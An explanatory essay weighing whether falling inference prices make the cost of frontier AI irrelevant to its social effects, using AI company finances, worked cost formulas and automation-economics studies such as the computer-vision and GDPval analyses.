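# Do falling running costs make the cost of frontier AI irrelevant to its effects on society?

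## Which costs the dispute is about

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and do office work. The price of any given level of ability has been falling several-fold a year, while the companies have spent more and more on building frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given date. Some observers conclude from the falling prices that cost no longer matters to AI's effects on society, because running a model costs very little compared with the value of the work it does. Others reply that training, chips, energy and investment still determine which systems exist, who can use the best ones and who bears the harms. The two sides disagree partly about facts and partly because they use the word "cost" for different sums of money.

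### How a bill arises

Providers charge by the token, a piece of text about three quarters of a word long. They charge for both the tokens a user sends (input) and the tokens the model writes (output), and output usually costs several times more. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

Suppose a user sends that model a stack of contracts 100,000 tokens long, roughly 75,000 words, and gets back a report of 20,000 tokens. The input costs 100,000 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $1, the output costs 20,000 × $50 / 1,000,000 = $1, and the bill is $2. Anthropic's cheaper Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 and $10 per million, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a research firm's profile of the company. The same request then costs 20 cents plus 20 cents, or $0.40. (The two models are not equally good, so a user who switches has bought something different.)

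Agents, meaning models that work through a job in many steps, run up much larger bills. An agent that repairs a program reads files, edits them, runs tests and reads the results, and each step is a new call to the model. In the simplest setup, every call sends the whole history again. If each of 50 calls adds 2,000 tokens, the final history is 100,000 tokens long, but the provider charges for 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2.55 million input tokens. At $10 per million, that comes to $25.50, whereas reading the final history once would cost $1. Providers reduce the bill by discounting input that the model has already processed. Even so, the length of the job affects the bill at least as much as the list price does.

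A subscriber on a $20 monthly plan pays nothing extra per request until they reach the plan's limit. According to Sacra, subscriptions made up 21% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and metered use made up the rest.

### Fixed, marginal and average cost

Training produces the model. The company pays for it once per model, however much customers use the result, so it is a fixed cost. Inference is running the finished model to produce an answer, and its cost recurs with every use. It is the main part of the marginal cost, which is the cost of one more unit of use, such as one more task.

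The average cost of a task includes both the cost of developing the model and the marginal cost of running the task. If a company spends F on development and m on running each task, and customers bring it N tasks, the average cost is F/N + m. Suppose F is $1 billion and m is 40 cents. The average cost is $10.40 with 100 million tasks and 50 cents with 10 billion, while the marginal cost is 40 cents in both cases. If the company charged 45 cents per task, it would earn 5 cents above marginal cost on each one, but after 10 billion tasks it would have recovered only half of the $1 billion it spent on development.

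Real inference does not fit the textbook as well, because companies have to reserve computing capacity long before customers turn up. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing that the company has committed to about $895.4 billion of future spending, mostly on computing. Sacra put the part due within twelve months at $69.8 billion, compared with $13.8 billion of contracted revenue that Anthropic had yet to earn. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, noted that Anthropic has to pay although its customers can leave at any time.

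So much of the running cost behaves like a fixed cost. While a company has idle machines under contract, one more task costs it little beyond electricity. Once those machines are full, one more task costs whatever the company has to pay for extra machines that week. Anthropic had no spare capacity in the third quarter of 2026, when it bought about $5 billion of short-term computing that it said "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals. The marginal cost of the same request can therefore vary widely without any change in the model.

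### How AI companies divide their spending

Outsiders can separate research costs from inference costs for only a handful of companies. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, covers Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai in *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*. "Compute" means computing capacity, and research compute here includes experiments and the production of synthetic training data as well as the final training run. The shares below come from Epoch AI's published dollar figures.

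| Company and period | Total spending | Research compute | Inference | Staff | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $9.7 billion | 42% | 28% | 30%, including everything else | (in staff) |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $314 million | 45% | 12% | 15% | 27% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $312 million | 59% | 3% | 23% | 15% |

The Chinese figures come from documents that the two companies had to publish when they listed their shares. The Anthropic figures are less reliable, and Epoch AI itself calls them somewhat speculative. It started from press reports of Anthropic's own late-2025 projections, which put revenue at $4.5 billion and gross margin at 40%, and inferred that the remaining 60%, or $2.7 billion, paid for inference.

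The blogger Zitron published OpenAI's audited accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025*, after the *Financial Times* had verified them. OpenAI had $13.07 billion in revenue in 2025 and spent $34 billion. It spent $19.18 billion on research and development, $7.5 billion on the direct cost of what it sold, $5.73 billion on sales and marketing, and $1.57 billion on administration. For every dollar of revenue, OpenAI spent 57 cents on delivering the service and $2.60 in total. The $2.60 is a rough guide to average cost, since much of 2025's research went into models that OpenAI would sell later. These categories do not match those in the table, because research and development includes salaries as well as computing.

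"Training cost" can mislead here too. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of models it released. A training cost that covers only the final run leaves out the experiments that led up to it, which in this case made up nine tenths of the spending.

In the third quarter of 2026, the most recent period with a total, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, or 56% of its $17.5 billion in operating expenses. The share is 64% without a one-off $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable gifts. The $9.9 billion includes both serving customers and other computing, so the 2025 split between them is still the latest available.

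### Where a user's dollar goes

On the figures that Sacra took from the prospectus, Anthropic spent $1.03 for each dollar of revenue it booked in that quarter. About 58 cents went on computing and infrastructure, and another 45 on salaries, marketing, the donation charge and other costs. When a customer buys through a cloud platform such as Amazon's or Google's, the platform keeps a share of the payment. Futurum Group, in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, explains that Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue and enters the platform's share as a sales and marketing cost.

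The 58 cents goes largely to companies that own data centers. Epoch AI, in *The finances of AI*, estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, and that servers make up 60% of the total cost of owning it. If the owner charged Anthropic only what the data center cost, about 35 of the 58 cents would pay for servers. Chip designers such as Nvidia collect much of that money and pay part of it to their suppliers, above all memory makers, since memory accounts for 63% of the component cost of an AI chip.

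The power supplier's share is small. With the $38 billion spread over five years and interest ignored, running costs are about a tenth of the yearly total, or about six cents of the original dollar. Electricity is only part of that. This calculation is rough, and the data center owner's profit would shrink the other shares further. But the order of magnitude is probably right, so doubling electricity prices would add a few cents at most to a dollar's worth of AI.

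Customers' payments cover only part of what AI companies spend on cloud computing. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, including $10.59 billion for research and development and $6.05 billion counted as cost of revenue. The total was $1.32 for every dollar of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI's other income was far too small to cover the difference, so investors were paying for much of the computing.

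### Four quantities that people confuse

Claims that AI is getting cheaper or more expensive usually refer to one of four numbers. The price per token is the rate a provider lists. The fixed-ability price is the lowest price any provider charges for a set level of performance on a given date. Cost per task is the whole inference bill for completing a task, or the price per token times the tokens used. At the frontier, it means the bill when the best available model does the work. Total spending is what all buyers pay together.

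A made-up example shows how these costs can diverge. In year 1, the best model is priced at $10 and $50, as in the earlier example, and customers send it a million requests of the size used there. By year 2, a small model priced at $2 and $10 is as good as last year's best, and the million requests move to it. The newest frontier model is priced at $8 and $40, and it is good enough that customers give it 100,000 long jobs, each of which takes as many tokens as 50 of the old requests.

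| Quantity | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens at the frontier, input and output | $10 and $50 | $8 and $40 |
| Fixed-ability price of the year 1 request | $2.00 | $0.40 |
| Cost per task at the frontier | $2.00 | $80.00 |
| Total spending | $2 million | $8.4 million |

Every price on the list has fallen, and last year's ability costs a fifth of what it did, yet customers are spending four times as much. These facts are consistent because a "task" in year 2 is a larger piece of work, and people now want to buy the larger piece. Whether the $80 is expensive depends on what a person would have charged for the same job, which is a separate comparison.

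Anthropic's revenue has grown even as its prices have fallen. It priced Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5 at less than half the rate of Mythos Preview, a restricted model from two months earlier, and described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases, so the price of a fixed level of ability fell. Nolan reported that price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026, but revenue still rose 47%, from $11.6 billion to $17 billion. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026.

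Long jobs explain some of this growth. In September 2026 Anthropic described a biology project in which about 950 agents used 210 million tokens over 21 hours. At Fable's list price, before any discounts, that would cost between $2,100 (all input tokens) and $10,500 (all output tokens). The cost is high because of the number of agents, since each used only about 220,000 tokens, less than twice as many as the contract request above.

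Total spending by users also differs from capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the expected capital expenditure of the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion for the year. The return on this investment depends on what users will pay later, and it can lose money even if every user is happy with the price.

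### Three senses of "irrelevant"

Calling a cost irrelevant to an outcome is a stronger claim than calling it small. It means the outcome would be much the same if the cost were, say, ten times higher or lower. Whether that is true depends on the outcome, and the claim that cost is irrelevant to AI's effect on society combines at least three different outcomes.

When people and firms decide whether to adopt AI at all, the relevant cost is the cost per task compared with what a person would be paid for the same work. The cost ratio is the first divided by the second. If a lawyer would charge $200 for a report on a contract, an AI bill of $2 gives a ratio of 1% and a bill of $0.40 gives 0.2%, and it is hard to imagine that difference changing a buyer's decision. But a firm might want the same report on each of a million old files that it would never have paid anyone to read. The total would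 be $2 million at the higher price and $400,000 at the lower one, and that difference may well decide whether the firm goes ahead.

Another question is who builds the most capable systems and who controls them. Fixed costs matter most here, because a newcomer would still have to pay for research compute even if the price of a request fell to nothing. Anyone with the hardware can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer has less control over how it is used. Access can also depend on more than money. Anthropic charged the same for Mythos 5 as for Fable 5 but at first sold Mythos 5 only to partners it had selected, so other buyers could not get it by paying the list price.

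The remaining sense of "cost" is harm to people. Some harms are externalities, costs to people outside the sale that the price leaves out, such as a higher electricity bill for a household near a data center. Other harms may grow as the price falls, since cheaper inference also makes fraud cheaper to commit. A person could therefore believe both that cost is no longer a barrier to adoption and that low cost is a main reason to worry.

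## The case that cost hardly matters

Company heads, investors and economists have each made parts of this case, but few have made all of it. The full argument is that the price of any given AI ability falls fast, the work is worth far more than it costs to run the model, and whatever is too expensive today will soon be affordable. Anyone who wants to know what AI will do to society can therefore mostly ignore what it costs to run. The argument is about adoption, and its proponents generally accept that building frontier models is very expensive. Some of them are raising the money to do it.

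### What its holders have claimed

*Three Observations*, an essay that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted in February 2025, is the best-known version of this argument. He wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and that lower prices lead to much more use. By comparison, Moore's law, which made computers cheap, was a doubling every 18 months, or about 1.6-fold a year. As an example, he said the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. His own rule would give a fall of roughly 30-fold over a year and a half, so the example looks like an extreme case. He also conceded that the cost of intelligence constrains "a lot of things" for now.

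Altman went further that summer in *The Gentle Singularity*, predicting that the cost of intelligence will approach the cost of electricity once robots and software build the data centers. In July, Fortune (2025) reported, he said that OpenAI looked about to deliver "intelligence too cheap to meter", a phrase from a 1954 promise about nuclear power that was never fulfilled. By June 2026, according to Morales (2026), he was calling customers' token costs "a huge issue".

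In *Welcome to LLMflation*, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Appenzeller (2024) identified the cheapest model each month that scored at least 42 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. In November 2021 only GPT-3 could do it, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later a small open-weight model did it for $0.06, a thousandfold drop, or tenfold a year. He argued that every tenfold drop makes new uses viable. Someone who talked for ten hours a day could have a model process every word for about $2 a year.

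He also estimated that reading the whole Linux kernel, about 40 million lines of code, would cost under $1. That can't be right, because at six cents per million tokens, $1 buys about 17 million tokens, less than half a token per line. At ten tokens a line, the bill would be $24. His point mostly stands, since $24 is still small compared with a programmer's wage.

Both men have a financial interest in the answer, since OpenAI sells tokens and Andreessen Horowitz makes its money by backing start-ups, many of which buy them. Appenzeller did acknowledge that developers may have trained models on the exam itself. The thousandfold drop was in the price of 2021-level ability, and he noted that o1, OpenAI's best model at the time, cost $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 at its launch.

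Some founders already act on the argument. In *What if AGI is Free?*, Breunig described a founder who had told his team never to worry about model costs and had done well out of it over the previous year. Thiyagarajan Maruthavanan, who runs a start-up fund, wrote in Fortune in April 2025 that AI costs had gone from "prohibitive to negligible". But the start-up in his example was still complaining about its bill, even though it was running 500 GPT-4 queries per user session for under 50 cents, down from $5 in 2023.

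The economist Justin Wolfers of the University of Michigan made this case starkly in the Prof G Markets podcast episode *Why the AI Revolution Could Make or Break the Economy* (2025): "Price equals marginal cost. Marginal cost is zero." If AI companies compete, he reasoned, they earn little, all the work gets done, and the gains go to workers or their bosses. But if one company has a much better model than its rivals, it can charge an employer $499 a week for software that replaces a $500-a-week worker. Wolfers therefore ignores running costs and focuses on price, which depends on competition. The Aussienomics blog post *The most important conversation in economics we risk getting wrong* objected that marginal cost isn't zero, which is true, but Wolfers's argument only needs it to be small compared with a wage.

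In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) also expect the marginal cost of any measurable work to fall toward zero, but they don't conclude that cost stops mattering. In their model, the human time needed to check what machines produce becomes the scarce input.

### Too expensive today, affordable soon

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that recent progress depends on models using more inference per task, which makes inference a lasting expense. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of a given ability falls quickly, because developers can train small models to imitate large ones, newer models reach the same answer in fewer tokens, and chips improve. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the combined effect is a 5- to 10-fold fall per year. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) later measured a fall of about 13-fold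 per year.

Suppose the first AI that can do a difficult job costs $50,000 per job. If the price falls tenfold a year, it will be $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If it falls fivefold a year, it will be $10,000 and then $2,000. If a person would do the job for $2,000, the AI would match that price after about 17 months at the faster rate and two years at the slower one. The wait is fairly short even though the AI starts out 25 times as expensive as the person.

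Epoch AI gave reasons why running costs might fall more slowly. Models below some size probably can't be good general agents, however well developers train them. Small models that imitate large ones also seem more brittle, and they do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so some of the measured fall may not carry over to ordinary work. Someone can accept all this and still think that a price falling threefold a year makes most objections temporary. The software developer jyn (2026), in *tokens too cheap to meter*, expects that "very soon" quality and access will limit AI use much more than the number of tokens. Some people think this reasoning would hold even in a financial crash, because finished models would stay cheap to run whatever happened to their developers.

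The case is in tension with itself, because if each tenfold price cut makes new uses viable, then price was determining which uses existed. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), by its finance chief Sarah Friar, makes the same point as a sales pitch: "When the cost of useful intelligence falls, more work becomes worth doing." The day before it was published, OpenAI had cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%. The cost of such new work, like reading a firm's million old files, has to be compared with the value of the result rather than with a wage.

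### When AI is cheaper than a person

The claim that the bill is tiny beside the value of the work can be made exact. Let c be the inference cost of one attempt at a task, v the cost of having a person check the result, s the chance that an attempt succeeds, and w what a person would be paid to do the task. If a check finds a failure, the buyer tries again. The first attempt always happens, the second happens with probability 1 − s, the third with probability (1 − s)², and so on. The expected number of attempts is the sum of these, which is 1/s. Each attempt costs c + v, so AI is cheaper than the person when

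(c + v)/s < w.

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) compares c/s, the version without the cost of checking, with the cost of hiring an expert. The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, and that the checker catches every failure. The comparison also assumes that the expert gets the job right and nobody has to check their work, which favours the expert.

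Take inference at 3% of the human cost, checking at 20% and a success rate of one half.

| Case | c | v | s | Cost per finished task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.03w | 0.2w | 0.5 | 0.46w |
| Free inference | 0 | 0.2w | 0.5 | 0.40w |
| Checking cost halved | 0.03w | 0.1w | 0.5 | 0.26w |
| Inference ten times more expensive | 0.3w | 0.2w | 0.5 | 1.00w |
| Inference as expensive as the person | w | 0.2w | 0.5 | 2.40w |

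Making inference free would save 6% of the human cost, while halving the checking time would save 20%. The strongest point in the case that cost hardly matters is that a buyer in this position has little reason to care about further price cuts and a lot of reason to care about how long checking takes.

This argument holds only when costs fall. If inference became ten times more expensive, the saving would disappear. If it cost as much as the person, the buyer would pay 2.4 times the wage, and even a model that never failed and needed no checking would only match the person's cost. The case therefore depends on the cost ratio, c/w. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), agents cost between 4% and 10% of what human workers charged. But the evaluation group METR has devised an "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder describes as the level of spending above which the person works more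 cheaply than the agent. METR would not need such a measure if the ratio were always tiny.

In OpenAI's own data, checking a model's work cost far more than running the model. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected real tasks from 44 occupations and had experts compare the models' work with human work. On average, an expert took 404 minutes to do a task, at a cost of $361, and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt, at $86. GPT-5 cost 474 times less than the expert, or about 76 cents a task, and its work beat the expert's 39% of the time. With checking and retries included, using GPT-5 was only 1.63 times cheaper than hiring the expert.

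If GPT-5 had been free, that figure would still have been about 1.6. Halving the review cost would have raised it to about 3.2. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-5, which raises s, but the gains from better models are limited as long as reviewing takes people this much time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculated that review time alone would cap the speedup in GDPval at 3.6-fold, even if every draft were good enough.

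### If the assumptions fail

Independence is the weaker of the two assumptions, because a task that a model has failed once is probably a hard one. Huang (2026) gives an example in *The Retry Tax*. Half of the tasks have a 0.9 chance of success and the other half 0.1, so the average is still 0.5. After one attempt at each task, 90% of the unfinished tasks are hard ones. Two attempts finish 59% of the tasks, whereas independent attempts with a 0.5 chance each would finish 75%.

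With that mix in the worked example, retrying every task until it succeeds takes 5.6 attempts on average instead of 2 and costs 1.28w, which is more than the person costs. A sensible buyer would try once and hand the failures to a person, which costs 0.23w + 0.5w = 0.73w. That is still cheaper than using only a person, but the saving falls from 54% to 27%. Free inference would lower the cost only to 0.70w.

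Huang also replayed recorded runs of one software agent on 500 repair tasks. Allowing four attempts instead of one raised the share completed from 59.7% to 70.0% and the cost per completed task from $0.70 to $1.32. The fourth attempt cost about $10 for each extra task it finished, which is a steep rise but still cheap for a software repair. These costs include no human checking because the benchmark's tests decide whether a repair works. Automatic tests push v close to zero, so the case is strongest for tasks like these.

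Missed failures are more worrying. Suppose the checker in the worked example catches nine failures in ten, and each failure that slips through costs the buyer L. An attempt is now accepted 55% of the time, and one accepted result in eleven is bad. The expected cost is 0.42w + 0.09L, so AI is cheaper only if L is below about 6.4w. Free inference would raise that limit only to 7w. If a person would charge $200 to review a contract, AI is cheaper only if a missed error costs less than about $1,300, or $1,400 with free inference.

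Lijo applies the same idea to working time and calls the turning point the "break-even defect cost". A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks is worth using only if each error takes less than 600 minutes to fix. *The Headless Firm* (2026) makes the argument more broadly. The damage from a wrong contract or financial settlement grows with the size of the deal, so for large deals the expected cost of errors can far exceed the computing bill, and better chips will not reduce the cost of those errors.

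These corrections weaken the claim that AI is vastly cheaper than people, but they strengthen the claim that inference prices don't determine AI's effects on society.

### Whether value grows faster than cost

The argument so far has assumed a task of fixed size, but Altman also considered what happens as models improve and cost more. In *Three Observations* he wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the "socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential". He therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

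If intelligence is measured so that each extra point takes ten times the resources, spending pays off only if each point multiplies value by more than ten. Exponential growth alone doesn't guarantee this, since value that triples with each point grows exponentially but quickly falls behind cost. "Super-exponential" means that the multiplier itself keeps growing, so that it eventually passes ten. If the multipliers are 5, 10, 20 and 40, value goes from 1 to 5, 50, 1,000 and 40,000 while cost goes from 1 to 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Value per dollar halves, stays there for a step, returns to its starting level, and then quadruples. Even if Altman is right, an investor could run out of money before value per dollar recovers.

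Altman offered no data for this claim. The closest thing to it is in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), which reports that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualized revenue grew from $2 billion to $6 billion and then to more than $20 billion. That is about $10 billion per gigawatt in all three years, so revenue kept up with the rapid growth in computing but didn't grow faster. Revenue is a poor measure of value, though, since customers presumably get more out of the product than they pay for it. Later the same month, Friar described a "mismatch" between what AI can do and the value companies are getting from it, according to *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar* (Estrada, 2026).

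The main objection is that the cost of using AI can grow faster than the wages it replaces. Ord points out that a software engineer costs about eight times as much for an eight-hour task as for a one-hour task. If AI's work is worth the wages it replaces, then a task twice as long is worth only twice as much. A model that handles tasks twice as long at three times the cost has therefore become less competitive with people, even though it is more capable.

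I don't think this affects the basic case for adoption. My reason is a distinction Ryan Greenblatt drew in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*.

Bills can rise because models do larger jobs, which would also have cost more if a person did them. They can also rise because models use more computing relative to the human cost of the same job. In the first case, c and w grow together and the result of the adoption rule does not change. Only the second case makes AI less competitive. Ord's objection therefore counts against Altman's claim about investment, but it counts against adoption only if the cost ratio is rising.

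Defenders of the stronger claim can reply that wages are the wrong comparison for work that no employer could buy at any wage. Friar (2026), in *The Work Now Within Reach*, cites an internal OpenAI model's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a mathematical question open for roughly 90 years. Hiring more mathematicians had not produced a solution. It is hard to say what share of AI's work is like this, but most of what companies buy today probably isn't.

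Checking could also add proportionally less to the cost of longer tasks. If a check takes 15 minutes regardless of the task's length, it adds 25% to the cost of a one-hour task and about 3% to the cost of an eight-hour task. With the other numbers from the worked example, the AI's cost falls from 0.56w to 0.12w.

The evidence on that point is discouraging. In GDPval, the models' win rates fell as tasks got longer. Catalini and colleagues expect checking to become harder as agents take on longer jobs with higher stakes. They also expect fewer people to be able to do it, because junior staff learn to judge work by doing the routine tasks that AI is taking over. If checking in the worked example rose from 0.2w to 0.5w, AI would cost 1.06w per finished task, and even free inference would only bring that down to what the person costs.

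## The case that cost still matters

People who think cost still matters mostly accept that prices have fallen, but they make three independent arguments. First, someone has to recover what a model cost to develop. Second, firms automate a task only if the saving covers every cost of switching to AI, not just inference. Third, a low price can leave out harm to people who had no part in the sale. One way to test each argument is to ask whether it would still hold if inference were free.

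### Someone has to recover the fixed cost

The earlier formula for the average cost of a task also works for tokens. With m as the cost of processing a million tokens, and Q as the number of millions a company sells before it replaces the model, the average cost per million is

F/Q + m.

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and $2 per million tokens to run. A developer that sells 100 trillion tokens has to add $10 per million to recover the development cost, so its average cost is $12 per million. A developer that sells 1,000 trillion tokens has to add only $1, so its average cost is $3. If both charge $4, the smaller developer loses $800 million, while the larger one has $1 billion left after all its costs, enough to develop another model at the same cost.

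The larger developer could also keep its price high and spend $10 billion on development. Its average cost would then be $12, the same as the smaller rival's with its $1 billion model, and buyers who care mainly about quality would have little reason to choose the rival.

Free inference would not help the smaller developer. If m were zero, its average cost would be $10 and its rival's $1, so its tokens would cost ten times as much as its rival's instead of four times.

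*AI and the Economy* (2026) uses the same cost structure to explain why AI-intensive industries tend toward concentration. One of its examples of how far AI can scale is Medvi, a telehealth start-up with two employees that is reportedly on track for about $1.8 billion in annual revenue. Medvi does not develop a frontier model, so it is better evidence that a tiny firm can grow very large by using AI. This suggests that the advantage of size belongs more to developers than to their customers. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) adds that a company with its own cloud platform and an established software business can spread one model's cost over many products and reserve scarce chips before others do.

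Developers also incur development costs again with each new model. Suppose the two developers sell those quantities per year, but competition forces them to replace their models every four months. Each model then sells a third as many tokens, and the average cost rises from $3 to $5 for the larger developer and from $12 to $32 for the smaller one. Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview after two months, so four months is not an extreme assumption. The example overstates the burden, because much of the research for one model carries over to the next, and developers can keep selling old models at a discount.

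Competition makes it harder to recover F. If price equaled marginal cost, as Justin Wolfers reasoned, both developers would charge $2 and each would lose the entire $1 billion, however many tokens it sold. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Neural Network Effects* describes a similar market, in which companies compete fiercely on price while their growing fixed costs push the industry toward concentration. Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating intelligence* (2025) also finds fierce competition and economies of scale that may concentrate the market. Such competition and economies of scale can coexist only while investors, a profitable parent company or a government pays for development.

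OpenAI's 2025 accounts fit this description only partly. The company charged well above marginal cost, but the margin covered less than a third of its research and development spending.

An earlier version, Korinek and Vipra (2024), reported that training costs for the most advanced models had grown about 3.1-fold a year for 15 years. At that rate, training costs grow tenfold in about two years, and a developer has to sell ten times as many tokens to keep the training cost per token sold the same.

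The argument that cost still matters is about who can keep building frontier models, which depends on development budgets, and whether prices will stay low. It gives a firm no reason to refuse AI at today's price. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* concedes that smaller models, open-weight releases and rented computing make entry easier. Someone who downloads an open-weight model pays none of the development cost, F, but its developer did, and the next such model will appear only if someone pays that cost again.

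### Which tasks are worth automating

An AI system costs money to set up as well as to run, and a firm with little work for it may never earn that money back. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) estimated how often this happens with computer vision, meaning software that interprets images. They used a US Labor Department database of occupations to identify 414 tasks the software might do, such as inspecting products for defects, and surveyed people familiar with the tasks about how accurate a worker has to be. They then compared the estimated cost of building an equally accurate system and running it for five years with what firms of different sizes pay people to do the task. They estimated that automation would save firms money on only 23% of this work, measured by pay.

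Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery whose five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. Automating the check would save about $14,000 a year in wages. They put the engineering cost of a vision system at $1.765 million up front and about $243,000 a year for maintenance. With benefits counted as well as wages, the bakery would need about 150 bakers to justify the engineering cost alone.

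The cost of inference has little effect on this result. Svanberg and colleagues assumed that computing costs 40 cents per hour of use and that the machine runs for as many hours as the people it replaces, which they considered an upper bound. That comes to $800 a year for a full-time worker, or about 1% of the cost of one of the bakers in their example. Even with running costs that low, automation would have lost firms money for 77% of the work. The result hardly changed when they varied the price of computing between 10 cents and $1 per hour, before allowing for idle time.

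Sharing a system between firms mattered far more. With free data, free computing and only a small engineering team, the 23% rose to 49%. With one system doing each task for the whole country, it rose to 88%. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that this would happen quickly, because a vendor has to persuade many firms one at a time and some won't hand over their data.

Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), including four of the same researchers, returned to the question in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* with a model in which AI can also do part of a task. They found that automation was worthwhile for work accounting for only 10.8% of the pay if each firm built its own system, but 96.7% if firms in the same narrow industry shared one. They consider such sharing realistic in the near term, so their conclusion on this point is more optimistic than the 2024 paper's.

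The exact percentages are uncertain. Svanberg and colleagues took the $1.765 million from a single case study of a forecasting project and applied it to every task. About 40% of the tasks also need more accuracy than any system in their cost data had reached, so they had to extrapolate. But when they changed the cost assumptions one at a time, including cutting engineering costs by 80%, the share never rose above 33%.

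### From vision tasks to the whole economy

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024, applied the 23% to AI in general. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper that first circulated in 2024, estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity over ten years. This is the amount an economy produces from a given quantity of labor and capital. He multiplied four numbers, which the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out beside those of other economists:

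0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66%.

Acemoglu estimates how much AI will raise productivity over ten years by multiplying four numbers: the share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect, the share of those tasks that firms would profit from automating, the saving in labor costs on each one, and labor's share of the value produced. The first two multiply to 4.6%, the source of his often-quoted figure that AI will profitably automate about 5% of tasks. He then lowered his estimate of the productivity gain to less than 0.53%, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

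If every exposed task became profitable, the 0.23 would become 1 and the gain would be 2.9%, or 4.3 times as much. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, objected that Acemoglu had in effect assumed that AI would get no cheaper for ten years, and had applied a figure for vision to all exposed tasks. Using cost scenarios from the vision study, they estimated that about 50% of exposed tasks would be profitable after ten years if costs fell 22% a year, and about 80% if costs fell 50% a year. The table uses these shares in Acemoglu's formula and keeps his other numbers.

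| Share of exposed tasks worth automating | Assumption behind it | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10.8% | Li and colleagues: each firm builds its own system | 0.3% |
| 23% | Svanberg and colleagues: each firm builds its own system | 0.66% |
| 50% | Aghion and Bunel: costs fall 22% a year | 1.4% |
| 80% | Aghion and Bunel: costs fall 50% a year | 2.3% |
| 96.7% | Li and colleagues: firms in an industry share one system | 2.8% |
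| 100% | Cost rules out nothing | 2.9% |

The larger gains in the table are probably too high, because a task that has only just become worth automating saves very little, but the formula applies the full 27% saving to it. Cheaper AI could also raise the saving on tasks that firms already automate, which would make the actual gains larger.

Cost affects these estimates, but what AI can do affects them more. Even the 2.9% is only about 0.3 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel's own estimate is 0.68 points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's, mostly because they assume that AI affects 60% of tasks and saves 40% of the labor cost, while he assumes 20% and 27%.

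Other forecasters also assume that firms will not use AI everywhere they could. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* puts the exposed share of labor income at 40%, twice Acemoglu's figure, but assumes, as he does, that firms will not find all of it profitable to automate. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, has AI reaching 20%, 40% or 60% of its possible uses by 2030, depending on the scenario. Slow adoption, as well as cost, could hold down those percentages, because they measure how far AI has spread.

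### What falling prices have done to the 23%

When the vision study came out, co-author Neil Thompson said through the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that even if costs fell 20% a year, automating vision tasks would take decades to pay off for firms. The fastest decline in the study was 50% a year. By most estimates, the price of a given ability in language models has since fallen by at least 80% a year.

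But this fall is in the price of inference, which had almost no effect on the 23% figure. Even if inference had been free, the bakery would have faced the same engineering bill. Svanberg and colleagues had warned that the costs that fall fastest matter less and less, because the slower-falling ones come to determine the pace of change.

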